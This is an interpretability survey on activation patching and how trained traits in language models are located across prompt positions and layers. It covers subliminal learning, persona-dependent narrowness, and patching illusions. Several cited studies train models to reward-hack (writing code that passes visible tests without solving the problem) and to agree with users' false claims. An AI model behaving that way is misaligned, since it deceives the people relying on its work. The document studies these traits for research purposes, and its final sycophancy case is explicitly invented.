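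The experimenter can also run the single-position sweep in reverse, by putting control states into the trait model. If two tokens carry the trait, replacing one of them removes it when both are needed, but not when either is enough. So even if no single replacement removes the trait, it may still depend on prompt states that can substitute for each other.

Leave-one-out restoration can make a token that matters look dispensable. If the experimenter restores token 4 to its control values at layer 10, for example, that token can still attend to the trait states around it in layers 11 and above and regain the trait information it lost. Holding the token at its control values in all the higher layers prevents this.

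Near the top of a layer-by-position map, a patch may have no effect even if its position still holds the information. After the top layer, only a patch at the last position can change the next token. If patches at token 2 stop working above layer 25, later tokens may have finished attending to that token.

Real results can fail to match any single column of the table. For example, if any three of the five tokens are enough to produce the trait, no single position produces it and no single restoration removes it. Swapping random sets of one, two, three and four positions would reveal such a threshold. Testing every set is impractical for a long prompt, since 50 tokens have about $10^{15}$ subsets. The four sweeps in the table need only 200 patched runs for a prompt of that length at one layer.

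### A preference attached to the model's name

One trained trait fits the first case well. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal preferences like the fondness for owls described earlier. They fine-tuned each student on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love a particular animal. They asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted the replies that named the animal.

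Most of the students were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." The preference depended heavily on that prompt. With one adapter size, students of the wolf-preferring teacher named a wolf in 50.4 per cent of replies with the default prompt and 12.9 per cent with an empty one. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9 per cent.

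LoRA keeps the trained change in separate adapter matrices, so Nief and colleagues could switch that change on and off at each token. The cat and eagle students kept most of their preference when the adapters were active only at the tokens of the name "Qwen", and lost nearly all of it when the adapters were active everywhere except those tokens. Adapters in the feed-forward networks of the first half of the layers, active only at the name, were enough to produce the effect.

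This experiment varies the weights at one position, so it shows where the trained weights add the preference. An activation patch tests where later tokens can read it. Nief and colleagues copied only the feed-forward outputs in the first half of the layers, from a student with the default prompt into the original model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The preference appeared when they patched any of many positions, including ones far from the name, but not when they patched the last token before the reply. They conclude that attention has to process the signal before it can affect the answer.

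The patches alone would suggest the second case, in which any of several positions is enough, but the adapter experiment shows that the student normally writes the preference at one position. Both results can be true because the state at a position can be sufficient even if the trait model doesn't rely on it.

Nief and colleagues point out that adapter changes at different positions may interfere with one another. A smaller set of positions that excludes the name might therefore still produce the preference, even though activating the adapters everywhere except the name produced only a weak one.

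They also tested students trained and evaluated with an empty system prompt, where the only tokens common to every conversation are the chat template's markers. Activating the adapters only at those markers recreated the preference, and activating them everywhere else removed it. Fine-tuning without a chat template also removed it.

This is direct evidence that template tokens can carry a trained trait, but the trait was weak. Across the adapter sizes tested, the wolf rate with an empty prompt peaked at 19.9 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for students trained with a different system prompt. For owls, the peak was 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent.

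The paper also reports that the preference first strengthened and then weakened as the adapters grew, and that it disappeared under full fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that LoRA is the whole explanation. Hu, Koyejo and Potts strengthened subliminal learning by adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, and by training only the embedding matrix, which holds the initial vector for each token. Both changes produced the effect even in models that had shown none under the usual procedure. The added tokens are the same in every training example, so their effect fits the idea that training attaches the preference to fixed parts of the prompt.

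### System prompt or assistant header

Template tokens appear in every conversation, whereas a particular system prompt appears only where someone has put it. Whether a trait depends on one or the other should therefore affect how widely it shows up. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this link with trained traits in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*.

They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, to reason concisely, to praise users' correct answers in arithmetic, or to write code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, a form of *reward hacking*. To test the models trained on praise for sycophancy, they gave them wrong answers and counted how often the models confirmed them. For each behaviour, they trained a separate model under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 models in all. They then measured how *narrow* each trait was:

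$$\text{Narrowness} = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}$$

Qwen3-4B trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of replies under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under others. The difference, or narrowness, was 16.6 points. It was 61.9 points in a separate experiment whose training prompt described a nerdy, playful mentor.

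To find the positions behind this difference, Zhao and colleagues patched the original model's residual stream into the trained model one layer at a time, using the method from their earlier paper on emergent misalignment, *The piggyback hypothesis of generalization*. They patched either the *prefix* (the system prompt and the tokens that open the user's turn) or the *assistant header* (the template tokens that open the reply). Every model ran under its own training prompt.

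In the models with narrow goblin habits, patching the prefix greatly reduced mentions of goblins, while patching the header had little effect. The model trained as a helpful assistant showed the opposite pattern. For reward hacking, the header mattered more in most models, but the prefix became more important as the trait became narrower. Patching the middle layers had the largest effects. In the helpful-assistant model, patching the header at layer 16 reduced reward hacking from 72 to 46 per cent, while patches in layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35 left it intact.

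This pattern fits how the prompts are built. If training changes what the model computes at the assistant header, the change is available under any system prompt, whereas a change at the words "playful and wise AI mentor" has no effect when those words are absent. This may also explain why narrow and broad versions of the same trait can give opposite results in a position study.

The patches test only what the trained model relies on. A small loss after patching the header might mean that the header carries little of the trait, or that the prefix is enough on its own. Patching the header and prefix together, and putting the trained states into the original model, would distinguish these explanations. The system prompts also range from 5 words to more than 20, so a prefix patch replaces many more states in some models than in others.

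The results don't isolate the last prompt token either, because the header also contains the template tokens just before it, and any of these tokens could be responsible for the drop from 72 to 46 per cent. A patch at one layer also leaves the trained model's keys and values in place in the lower layers, so the remaining 46 per cent might not come from other positions.

A trait's position may depend on earlier training as well as on the current prompt. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the goblin habit without a system prompt and then again under other prompts, its average narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. If position varies with narrowness, the first round of training should have made the model rely more on the header. The same patches could be used to test this.

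### When every single position fails

Tasks learned from examples in a prompt seem to fit the third case, in which many positions are needed together. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* tested Llama-3.2-3B on eight such tasks, without training a trait into the model. Each prompt gave five worked examples, such as words converted to capital letters, followed by a new word. The patches inserted states averaged over ten prompts for another task. An output counted as a *transfer* if it was correct for that other task.

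Replacing the state at the last token of the examples, or at the first token of the new word, produced no transfers at any of the 28 layers. Neither is the last prompt token, so this result doesn't test the final-token hypothesis. Replacing the states at all the example tokens at layer 8 was much more effective. When states from the capital-letters task were inserted into a prompt whose task was to repeat a word, 96 per cent of 50 outputs followed the capital-letters task. Replacing only the states at the answer tokens gave 94 per cent, and replacing only those at the question tokens gave none.

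Testing random subsets of the answer tokens shows how many positions the transfer required. The results are averages over three task pairs that transferred well.

| Answer tokens replaced | Transfer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 7 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| All, about 19 | 90% |

Choosing the tokens more systematically didn't help. Replacing every other answer token gave 2 per cent, and replacing all the answer tokens of one example gave none. The paper concludes that each answer position contributes necessary information.

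Its other experiments suggest instead that the transfer may require nearly every position because the recipient's own examples demonstrate a competing task. Setting the last example token to zero at layer 14 left the model's accuracy on its original task at 100 per cent, so the model could still do that task without that position. Similarly, if the experimenter replaces ten answer tokens, the other nine still support the original task and may outweigh the new one. In a neutral prompt, a few inserted states might be enough.

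A test with shuffled positions supports the same conclusion. Inserting the states in the wrong order still gave 55 per cent transfer for the capital-letters pair, compared with 95 per cent in the right order. If each position held its own indispensable piece of the trait, shuffling should have reduced transfer more.

The same problem can arise with a trained trait. The control model's states at unpatched positions may favour an English reply or an honest one, so a single trait state can fail to produce the trait even if it contains all of it. An experimenter can test this by replacing the competing states with neutral ones, such as averages over unrelated prompts, before inserting the trait state. The experimenter should first check that the neutral states don't stop the model from answering.

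Noise at the first token of the new word reduced accuracy by 53 to 100 per cent in layers 0 to 14, and by at most 7 per cent from layer 16 onward. The paper calls this position necessary. But the token is part of the word the model has to transform, so noise there in the lower layers may only hide the word. The result therefore doesn't show that this position carries the task.

Transfer reached 50 per cent in only 7 of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks, and the average over all pairs was 16.7 per cent. All seven pairs were among four tasks: writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters and doubling a number. Some failures seem to come from the design, since doubling a word has no correct answer. Others depended on format, as when states from a task that used capitals didn't transfer to a version of the same task that added a full stop.

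A recipient may be unable to use the inserted states at any position. If swapping every position also fails, a position sweep can't distinguish the four cases, because there is no successful transfer to trace.

### From earlier tokens to a later one

Before these studies, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that models store a sentence's sentiment partly at its commas and full stops, which are otherwise uninformative tokens. They called this the *summarization motif*. The sentiment comes from the prompt's text, so no training or persona is involved.

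In one test, researchers gave Pythia-2.8B a story in which Jack loves parties and another character hates them, and had it complete "Jack feels very". They replaced the attention values with those from a story with the feelings reversed, while keeping the attention weights fixed. They measured how much this reduced the margin between positive and negative words.

| Values replaced | Change in margin |
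|---|---|
| The phrases about parties, with the punctuation held fixed | −38% |
| The commas and full stops | −37% |
| All values | −75% |

The punctuation contributed about as much as the phrases themselves. The experimenters had to hold the punctuation fixed, because otherwise a change to "loves" would also have altered the comma after it, and they would have attributed both effects to the phrase. The two contributions add up almost exactly, so this is a fifth pattern, in which each position supplies part of the effect independently. Fixing the attention weights probably helped, since it removes one way that changes at different positions can interact.

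Tigges and colleagues found that full stops mattered more, relative to the phrases, when irrelevant text was added after each phrase. The effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the phrases when no text was added, and 1.15 times when 22 tokens were added. A position that matters in short prompts may therefore matter less in long ones.

The effect was similar in real film reviews. Removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82 per cent. Replacing the commas' whole states with an average reduced it to 81, so the direction accounts for nearly all of what the commas contributed. A trait can thus depend on one direction at several positions.

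Those experiments didn't map the movement by layer. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, map it for one position, the *end-of-turn token* that closes the user's message. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks, without training a preference into it or giving it a persona. The end-of-turn token isn't the last prompt token, because in Gemma's template the tokens that open the reply come after it.

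The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the end-of-turn state from one run into the other. They did this for 4,950 pairs drawn from 100 tasks. Copying the state at all layers flipped the choice in 56.9 per cent of 9,611 usable cases. Copying it at one layer at a time gave a sharply limited effect:

| Layer of the patch | Choices flipped |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 | Near zero |
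| 25 to 27 | Rising |
| 28 to 34 | More than half |
| 35 | Near zero |

A researcher who patched only at layer 20 or layer 40 would have concluded that the end-of-turn token plays no part. A probe could still predict the model's preferences from that token's state well above layer 35, so the drop at layer 35 doesn't mean that the choice has left the token. By then, the information has evidently reached the tokens that produce the answer, so editing the end-of-turn token is too late to affect it.

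Steering suggests where the choice was represented in earlier layers. Gilg and colleagues added a preference vector at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. This worked in layers 17 to 26 and was strongest at layer 23, where reversing the vector's sign moved the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to 0.99. Together, the two experiments fit the fourth case, with the choice moving from the tasks' tokens to the end-of-turn token around layer 25.

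The evidence for the first half of that path is weaker than for the second. It comes from a steering vector, and shows only that the vector can change the choice. When the researchers removed the preference direction from every token, 98 to 99 per cent of choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. So the model doesn't need that direction to choose, and the information that normally moves to the end-of-turn token may take another form.

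It is also unclear exactly what the end-of-turn token stores. In a follow-up on 200 cases, copying its state at all layers flipped 84 per cent of choices. Changing the labels "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" reduced the flip rate to 75 per cent, and replacing both tasks with unrelated ones reduced it to 31 per cent. Gilg and colleagues infer that the token stores both the preferred slot (first or second) and the identity of the preferred task.

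The 31 per cent suggests a signal about the slot, since the donor's tasks were no longer available. If the model prefers the same task in both orders, a stored slot would flip the choice, but a stored task identity would leave it unchanged. The remaining flips are therefore evidence of a stored identity only if the model originally chose different tasks in the two orders. If it chose the same task in both, the unrelated tasks may have reduced the flips because the copied state fit the new prompt poorly.

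A stricter test of whether information moves between positions would use actual states at both. The experimenter would swap the task tokens' states at layer 20, then repeat the swap while holding the end-of-turn token at its original values in all higher layers. If the swap changes the choice only when the end-of-turn token is not held fixed, the information passes through that token. For a trained trait, the same test could swap the system prompt's states and hold the assistant header fixed. This would show whether the header carries the trait itself or passes on what the model computed earlier.

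## Interpreting mixed results

Suppose swapping the last prompt token's state recovers 80 per cent of a trait, and swapping the states of all the earlier tokens recovers 70 per cent. Both measurements can be correct. Each gives the effect of one patch with the rest of the run left as it was, so the two need not add up to 100 per cent.

### Why recovered shares need not add up to one

Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the recovered shares when the experimenter puts trait states A and B into the control model separately, and $R_{AB}$ the share when both go in together. Then

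$$R_{AB} = R_A + R_B + X_{AB}$$

where $X_{AB}$, the *cross-interaction*, is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained. If the two swaps above recover 100 per cent together, the cross-interaction is −0.50.

A negative cross-interaction usually points to redundancy and a positive one to joint dependence, as with the interaction between state and suffix. If A and B recover 5 per cent each but 100 per cent together, the cross-interaction is 0.90. A third possibility is compensation, in which later layers change their output in response to the patch and cancel part of its effect. The measured share is then smaller than the patch's direct effect.

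The signs reverse when the experimenter removes states from the trait model and measures how much of the trait is lost. If the trait requires both A and B, removing A already eliminates it, so removing B as well has no further effect, and the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

With more than two components, every pair, triple and larger group can have its own cross-interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus all their cross-interactions. With 26 components, there are about 67 million cross-interactions, so nobody can measure them all.

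Vaidvanathan and colleagues took their main measurements from GPT-2 small on a name-completion task, which did not involve a trained trait. Given a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". They paired each of 1,000 such prompts with a comparison prompt in which no name was repeated. For every attention head, they measured how much the margin for the correct name rose when they put the head's normal output into the comparison run, and how much it fell when they put the head's comparison output into the normal run. The fall equals the rise plus the head's interaction with the rest of the model.

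For one head that copies the correct name, the rise was 2.575 and the fall was only 0.294. Of all 144 heads, it ranked first by the rise and twelfth by the fall. Other heads do much the same job in the normal run, so losing this one has little effect.

Nine heads that pass on information about the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Patching one of them into the comparison run did almost nothing, because that prompt contains no repeated name and the heads that use the information lack the input they need. All nine ranked in the top 26 by the fall in the margin, but only one did by the rise, in 19th place. Patching in only one direction will therefore miss either the components that have substitutes or the components that need others to have an effect, depending on the direction.

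Removing groups of heads gave a stranger result:

| Heads removed | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the known circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing the 26 most important heads (the circuit) did more damage than removing every head, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Removing the circuit had 129 per cent of the effect of removing all the heads, while removing only the other heads had 39 per cent. This is because the other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone.

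Some heads also compensated for the loss of others. One head in the last layer normally reduces the margin for the correct name, and removing it raises the margin by 0.36. After Vaidvanathan and colleagues had removed the main name-copying heads, the same head increased the margin, and removing it lowered the margin by 0.24. But three of the four heads that earlier work had described as the closest backups for the name-copying heads had about the same effect whether or not the name-copying heads were present, so a component that can replace another doesn't necessarily do so when the other is removed.

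How much of this an experimenter sees depends on the comparison prompt. The two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the comparison prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it had no repeated name. Experimenters can miss the problem entirely if they test only simple models. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, the interaction was zero for every component and input pair tested. A patching method that works well on such models may still give misleading results on a trained one.

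Redundancy can also explain why adding a state restores a behavior even though removing it has little effect. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a transformer trained on a copying task. Restoring the correct keys and values in the second attention layer returned accuracy on one subtask to normal, but replacing that layer's output with an average left the subtask largely intact. The first attention layer had already written the answer into the residual stream, so the second layer was sufficient for the subtask but not necessary.

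### Testing whether later layers compensate

One way to detect compensation is to repeat a patch while holding the outputs of later layers fixed. Huang and Liu (2026) did this in *When Every Choice Is Correct* for a model's choice of a number between 1 and 30, a preference the model already had, not one they trained into it.

On one prompt, Qwen3-4B normally chose 17. Increasing a single neuron's activation just before the answer changed the choice to 15. Both numbers begin with 1, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit. The second digit therefore changed because of the altered internal state, whereas the effect in the REACT experiment came from a different earlier word.

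Huang and Liu then undid the edit at the shared first digit in two ways, restoring either one attention head's output in a late layer or the outputs of all the other heads in that layer. Both repairs brought back 17, and their immediate contributions to the margin between 7 and 5 were similar, but their final effects on that margin differed by 0.119 nats. This difference came mostly from how the feed-forward blocks in the two layers above responded to each repair. When Huang and Liu held those blocks' outputs at their values from the edited run, the difference fell to 0.0025 nats.

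The evidence is narrow. The prompt was selected because the answer switched, and only one of twelve new wordings met the conditions for repeating the test, though the gap shrank for that wording too.

For a trained trait, the equivalent test patches the trait state into the control model twice, once normally and once with the later layers' outputs held at their pre-patch values. If the trait is much stronger in the second run, the later layers were cancelling it. However, because these layers' outputs no longer change with their inputs, the second run also lacks processing that the model normally needs. A weaker trait in that run could mean that the later layers have to act on the patched state to produce it.

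### How a direction can work through an unused pathway

A patch along one direction can change behaviour even when the model doesn't use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It requires a *disconnected* feature, which differs between the two runs but is ignored by later layers, and a *dormant* feature, which has the same value in both runs but would affect later layers if it changed. When a direction combines the two, the difference in the disconnected feature can cause the patch to change the dormant one, which then affects behaviour.

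In an example state with two coordinates, the first is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the trait score rises with the second. The patched direction is $\hat v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$.

| State | Disconnected coordinate | Dormant coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Trait model | 1 | 0 |
| Control model | −1 | 0 |
| Control model after swapping the whole state | 1 | 0 |
| Control model given the trait model's value along $\hat v$ | 0 | 1 |
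| Trait model given the control model's value along $\hat v$ | 0 | −1 |

Swapping the whole state has no effect, because it changes only the ignored coordinate. Swapping the value along $\hat v$ raises the dormant coordinate to 1, a value that neither model has, and the control model shows more of the trait. The reverse patch lowers the same coordinate to −1 and weakens the trait. Without the whole-state swap, an experimenter who added and removed this direction would wrongly conclude both that it was sufficient and that the model relied on it.

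Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the name-completion task. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer so that patching it changed which name the model chose. The direction seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little. They also found a direction for the same information in a place where the model does seem to use it, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than hidden feed-forward activations, many of whose directions have no effect on the layer's output.

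"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" shows that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 edit of the weights, so such an edit can insert a fact at a layer that never stored it. Similarly, if a rank-1 adapter produces a trait, this shows that a change at that layer can produce the trait, but ordinary fine-tuning might produce it somewhere else.

Wu and colleagues disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation in a 2024 reply. Makelov and colleagues themselves note an equivalent description, in which the layer contains two active directions whose effects normally cancel, and the patch moves only one. They find this implausible because it would have to happen in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components.

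Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask how much of a direction's effect the whole state can reproduce, which avoids having to choose between these descriptions. They prove that if an experimenter divides the difference between two states into perpendicular parts and patches them one at a time, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole difference, as long as the later layers respond roughly linearly. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example above, patching along $\hat v$ changes the dormant coordinate by +1 and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −1, for a total of 0.

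How far a part can exceed the whole depends on the angle $\theta$ between the average change of state and the direction to which the output responds. If all prompts share one such output direction, the largest possible ratio is approximately

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 60 degrees the ratio is 1.5, and at 80 degrees it is 3.4. The direction that achieves it lies halfway between the two.

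Training can find this direction, because distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used, learns which direction to swap by rewarding changes in the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied it to film reviews at the last token after the top layer, where swapping the whole state reproduces the full effect of changing the review. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the learned direction had three times that effect, and the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the full effect instead of rewarding larger effects without limit. They found the excess in the residual stream, so avoiding feed-forward activations isn't a complete safeguard. Lower in the network, learned directions had effects even at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

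A vector trained to produce the trait needs more scrutiny than the average difference between the trait model and the control model, because the trained vector was selected for its effect. Under the same assumptions as the formula, swapping the value along the average difference has about the same effect as swapping the whole state. For either kind of vector, the experimenter should also swap the whole state at the same token and layer, and treat any effect beyond that result as produced by the method. A vector with a smaller effect than the whole state passes this check, but part of its effect could still come from a pathway that the trait model doesn't use.

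### States that neither run would reach

The dormant coordinate of 1 in the example is one kind of mismatched state. Swapping several whole states can also create a mismatch, because each patched state is natural in its own run but now sits among states from the other run. Later layers then receive a combination they may never have processed in training.

Such a mixture can have a stronger effect than the source. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Pythia-410m two film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Swapping the whole states at those two words restored 120 per cent of the effect at layer 14 and 122 per cent at layer 15, where replacing the entire review gives 100 per cent by definition. Six other models never exceeded 100 per cent on the same test, so this isn't a general feature of partial swaps.

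*Represented but misread* reports recovered shares both above 100 per cent and below zero within one pair of models. The eight-layer combination described earlier, with fine-tuned layers below base layers, had a recovered share of 198 per cent. Taking only the first layer from the fine-tuned model raised the score to 0.73, above both the base model's 0.43 and the fine-tuned model's −0.04, for a recovered share of −64 per cent. Neither figure measures how much of the trained change the layers carry. The eight-layer combination also placed only 39 per cent of its probability on the two permitted answers, compared with 68 and 83 per cent for the original models, which suggests that something besides the judgement had changed.

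An output that neither run would give can come from a working mechanism rather than from damage. In the looped transformers of Liang and colleagues, the model holds the current entity at one position and picks the next relation at others. When they moved the state at the entity's position from one problem to another, the model applied the second problem's next relation to the first problem's entity. Neither run had that answer, but their account of the mechanism predicted it. An unusual result is good evidence only if the experimenter predicted it, rather than explaining it afterwards.

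Checking directly whether a patched state is realistic is harder. In its steering experiments, *Represented but misread* recorded how many shifted states stayed between the 1st and 99th percentiles of natural values along the steered direction. That check catches vectors that are too strong, but it would miss the illusory patch in the table, whose value along $\hat v$ exactly matches the trait model's and is unnatural only along another direction. It therefore helps to compare patched states with natural ones along many directions, and to test how much a foreign state from an unrelated prompt disturbs the recipient.

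### From result pattern to conclusion

The table below gives the strongest conclusion each pattern supports, assuming the patching code has passed its self-swap test and the text remains coherent.

| Result | Strongest justified conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| An exact swap works, but a constant vector fails | The trait model's states can produce the trait in the control model, and this vector at this strength can't stand in for them | Add position averages, then the full paired difference at the same layer |
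| A vector at all tokens works, but the same vector at the final token fails | A uniform shift can produce the trait, and one dose at the last token isn't enough | Match the total dose, then add the vector everywhere except the last token |
| A final-token vector steers the trait, but removing it changes nothing | The direction can influence the trait, but the trait model doesn't need it at that token and layer | Replace the trait model's whole final-token state with the control's |
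| Transfer works one way only | The state is sufficient but not relied on, or relied on but not sufficient, for the positions and layers swapped | Measure all four combinations, then swap more layers and tokens |
| The next-token score moves, but the written text doesn't | The state affects that prediction, but not enough to change the behaviour measured | Score later tokens on fixed text, and sample more replies |
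| Training runs disagree | Each result holds for its own trained model, and the training procedure has no single established outcome | Compare the raw scores, then train more matched pairs |

Whether transfer works in only one direction can depend on where the experimenter divides the network. *Represented but misread* repeated its layer combinations on short chat messages, where fine-tuning had lowered Apertus's score from −0.23 to −0.73. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's first eight layers returned the score to −0.27, undoing 92 per cent of the change. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's first eight layers lowered its score only to −0.31, or 16 per cent of the change. By these two results, the fine-tuned early layers are necessary for the drop in score but far from sufficient.

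With sixteen fine-tuned layers, however, the base model scored −0.70, reproducing 94 per cent of the change. The first eight layers evidently needed some of the next eight to be fine-tuned too. A failed transfer at one cut therefore shows only that the layers below it aren't enough. Moving the cut can show whether the missing contribution comes from layers soon after the original cut or only from those near the output.

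A shift in the next-token score can leave the written text unchanged because an answer changes only when another option overtakes it. Huang and Liu applied the same edit on eighteen prompts and measured the log-odds of 17 against 15. The log-odds fell on every prompt, by a median of 0.28 nats, which cuts the odds to about three quarters of what they were. That is enough to change the answer when the two numbers are almost tied. On a separate test prompt, the edit still influenced the prediction, but every continuation they tested remained 17. If an experimenter always takes the most probable token, a real but modest effect will look like no effect. Sampling many replies would show it as a small change in how often each answer appears.

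The reverse pattern, in which the text changes but later margins on fixed text don't, suggests that the effect came through a changed early word, as in the REACT experiment.

Training runs may disagree on the recovered share because its denominator differs between them. This happened with the third model of Braun and colleagues, which had the lowest share but the largest transferred gain. If the absolute gains differ in sign, the runs probably learned the trait in different ways, or the effect is too small to measure.

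### A worked case

Loos and Eberle come closest to applying all the main tests to the same trained traits. They swapped exact caches in both directions, but their main experiments include no additive patch, so the following case is invented.

Fine-tuning has made a model agree with false claims. This trait model does so in 60 per cent of replies and a well-matched control model in 10 per cent, so the total effect is 50 percentage points. The vector is the average difference at one middle layer, scaled to its average natural size. "Full state" means the keys and values of every prompt token at every layer.

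| Patch | Recovered share | Replies that agree with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the final token, into control | 0.20 | 20% |
| Whole final-token state at the same layer, into control | 0.35 | 27.5% |
| Constant vector at all prompt tokens, into control | 0.50 | 35% |
| Full trait state, into control | 0.90 | 55% |
| Full control state, into trait model | 0.85 of the trait remains | 52.5% |

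At the final token, the vector has a smaller measured effect than the whole state, so it doesn't show the excess effect that learned directions can have. The vector may be missing other relevant directions, or it may be a noisy estimate. The two effects may also be equal, since with 200 independent replies per condition, the 95 per cent interval for the 7.5-point difference runs from about −1 to 16. With 1,000 replies per condition, the same difference would have an interval from about 4 to 11, and the experimenter could then say that the vector is an incomplete copy of the final-token state.

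The figure of 0.35 is an average over prompts and doesn't mean that 35 per cent of the trait sits at the final token. The same average would appear if the final-token state produced the whole trait on about a third of the prompts and had no effect on the others. Per-prompt results would distinguish a weak effect on every prompt from a strong effect on some. If the effect is strong on only some prompts, the experimenter should find out what those prompts have in common before trying a better vector.

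The constant vector recovers 0.50 when applied at all tokens, compared with 0.20 at the final token alone. This pattern resembles the second row of the interpretation table, except that the final-token vector partly works. The dose controls described earlier would show whether the gain comes from a larger total dose or from better access to the trait.

This experiment can't separate two possible reasons why the vector scores 0.50 and the full state 0.90. The vector is an average, so it is the same for every token and prompt and lacks the variation in the full state. It is also added at only one layer, whereas the full state replaces the cache at every layer. Adding the full paired difference at the vector's layer would distinguish between these explanations. If the score rises to about 0.90, the missing part is variation between tokens and prompts. If it stays near 0.50, the lower layers'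 keys and values probably matter.

The full swap gives the clearest positive result. When the control model receives the trait model's prompt state, it shows nearly the whole trait (0.90 of the total effect). But when the trait model receives the control model's state, it still keeps most of the trait (0.85). The interaction is $1 - 0.90 - 0.85 = -0.75$ of the total effect, so the effect the state can produce largely overlaps with the effect the trait model's weights can produce without it.

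At most, the results show that the trait model's prompt state is enough to produce most of the trait, that the final-token state at the layer tested isn't, and that the trait model doesn't rely on its prompt state. This fits neither the final-token hypothesis nor the simplest version of the sequence-state hypothesis, which predicts a large loss of the trait in the reverse swap. The results also give little reason to expect that deleting the vector would remove the trait from the trait model, which keeps most of it even after losing the entire prompt state.

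Swapping the cached states of every prompt token except the last, at all layers, would show how much the final token adds to the full swap's effect of 0.90. If the effect stayed near 0.90, the transfer would not require the final token's cached state. If it were much smaller, the earlier states would produce the full effect only in combination with the final token's state. The experimenter should also swap the final token's cache alone at all layers, because the 0.35 result came from a patch at one layer and can't be subtracted from 0.90.

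The reverse effect may be weak because the trait model still processes each reply token with its own weights after the experimenter replaces the prompt state, so it can rebuild the missing states as it writes. This is plausible, since Loos and Eberle found that replacing only the prompt tokens before the last one was generally not enough to remove sycophancy. The experimenter can test this by extending the control cache to the reply tokens. If agreement with false claims then falls to about 10 per cent, the trait depends on cached states, including ones the model creates during the reply. If it stays near 50 per cent, the trained weights can produce the trait at each new token without reading any altered state from earlier ones.
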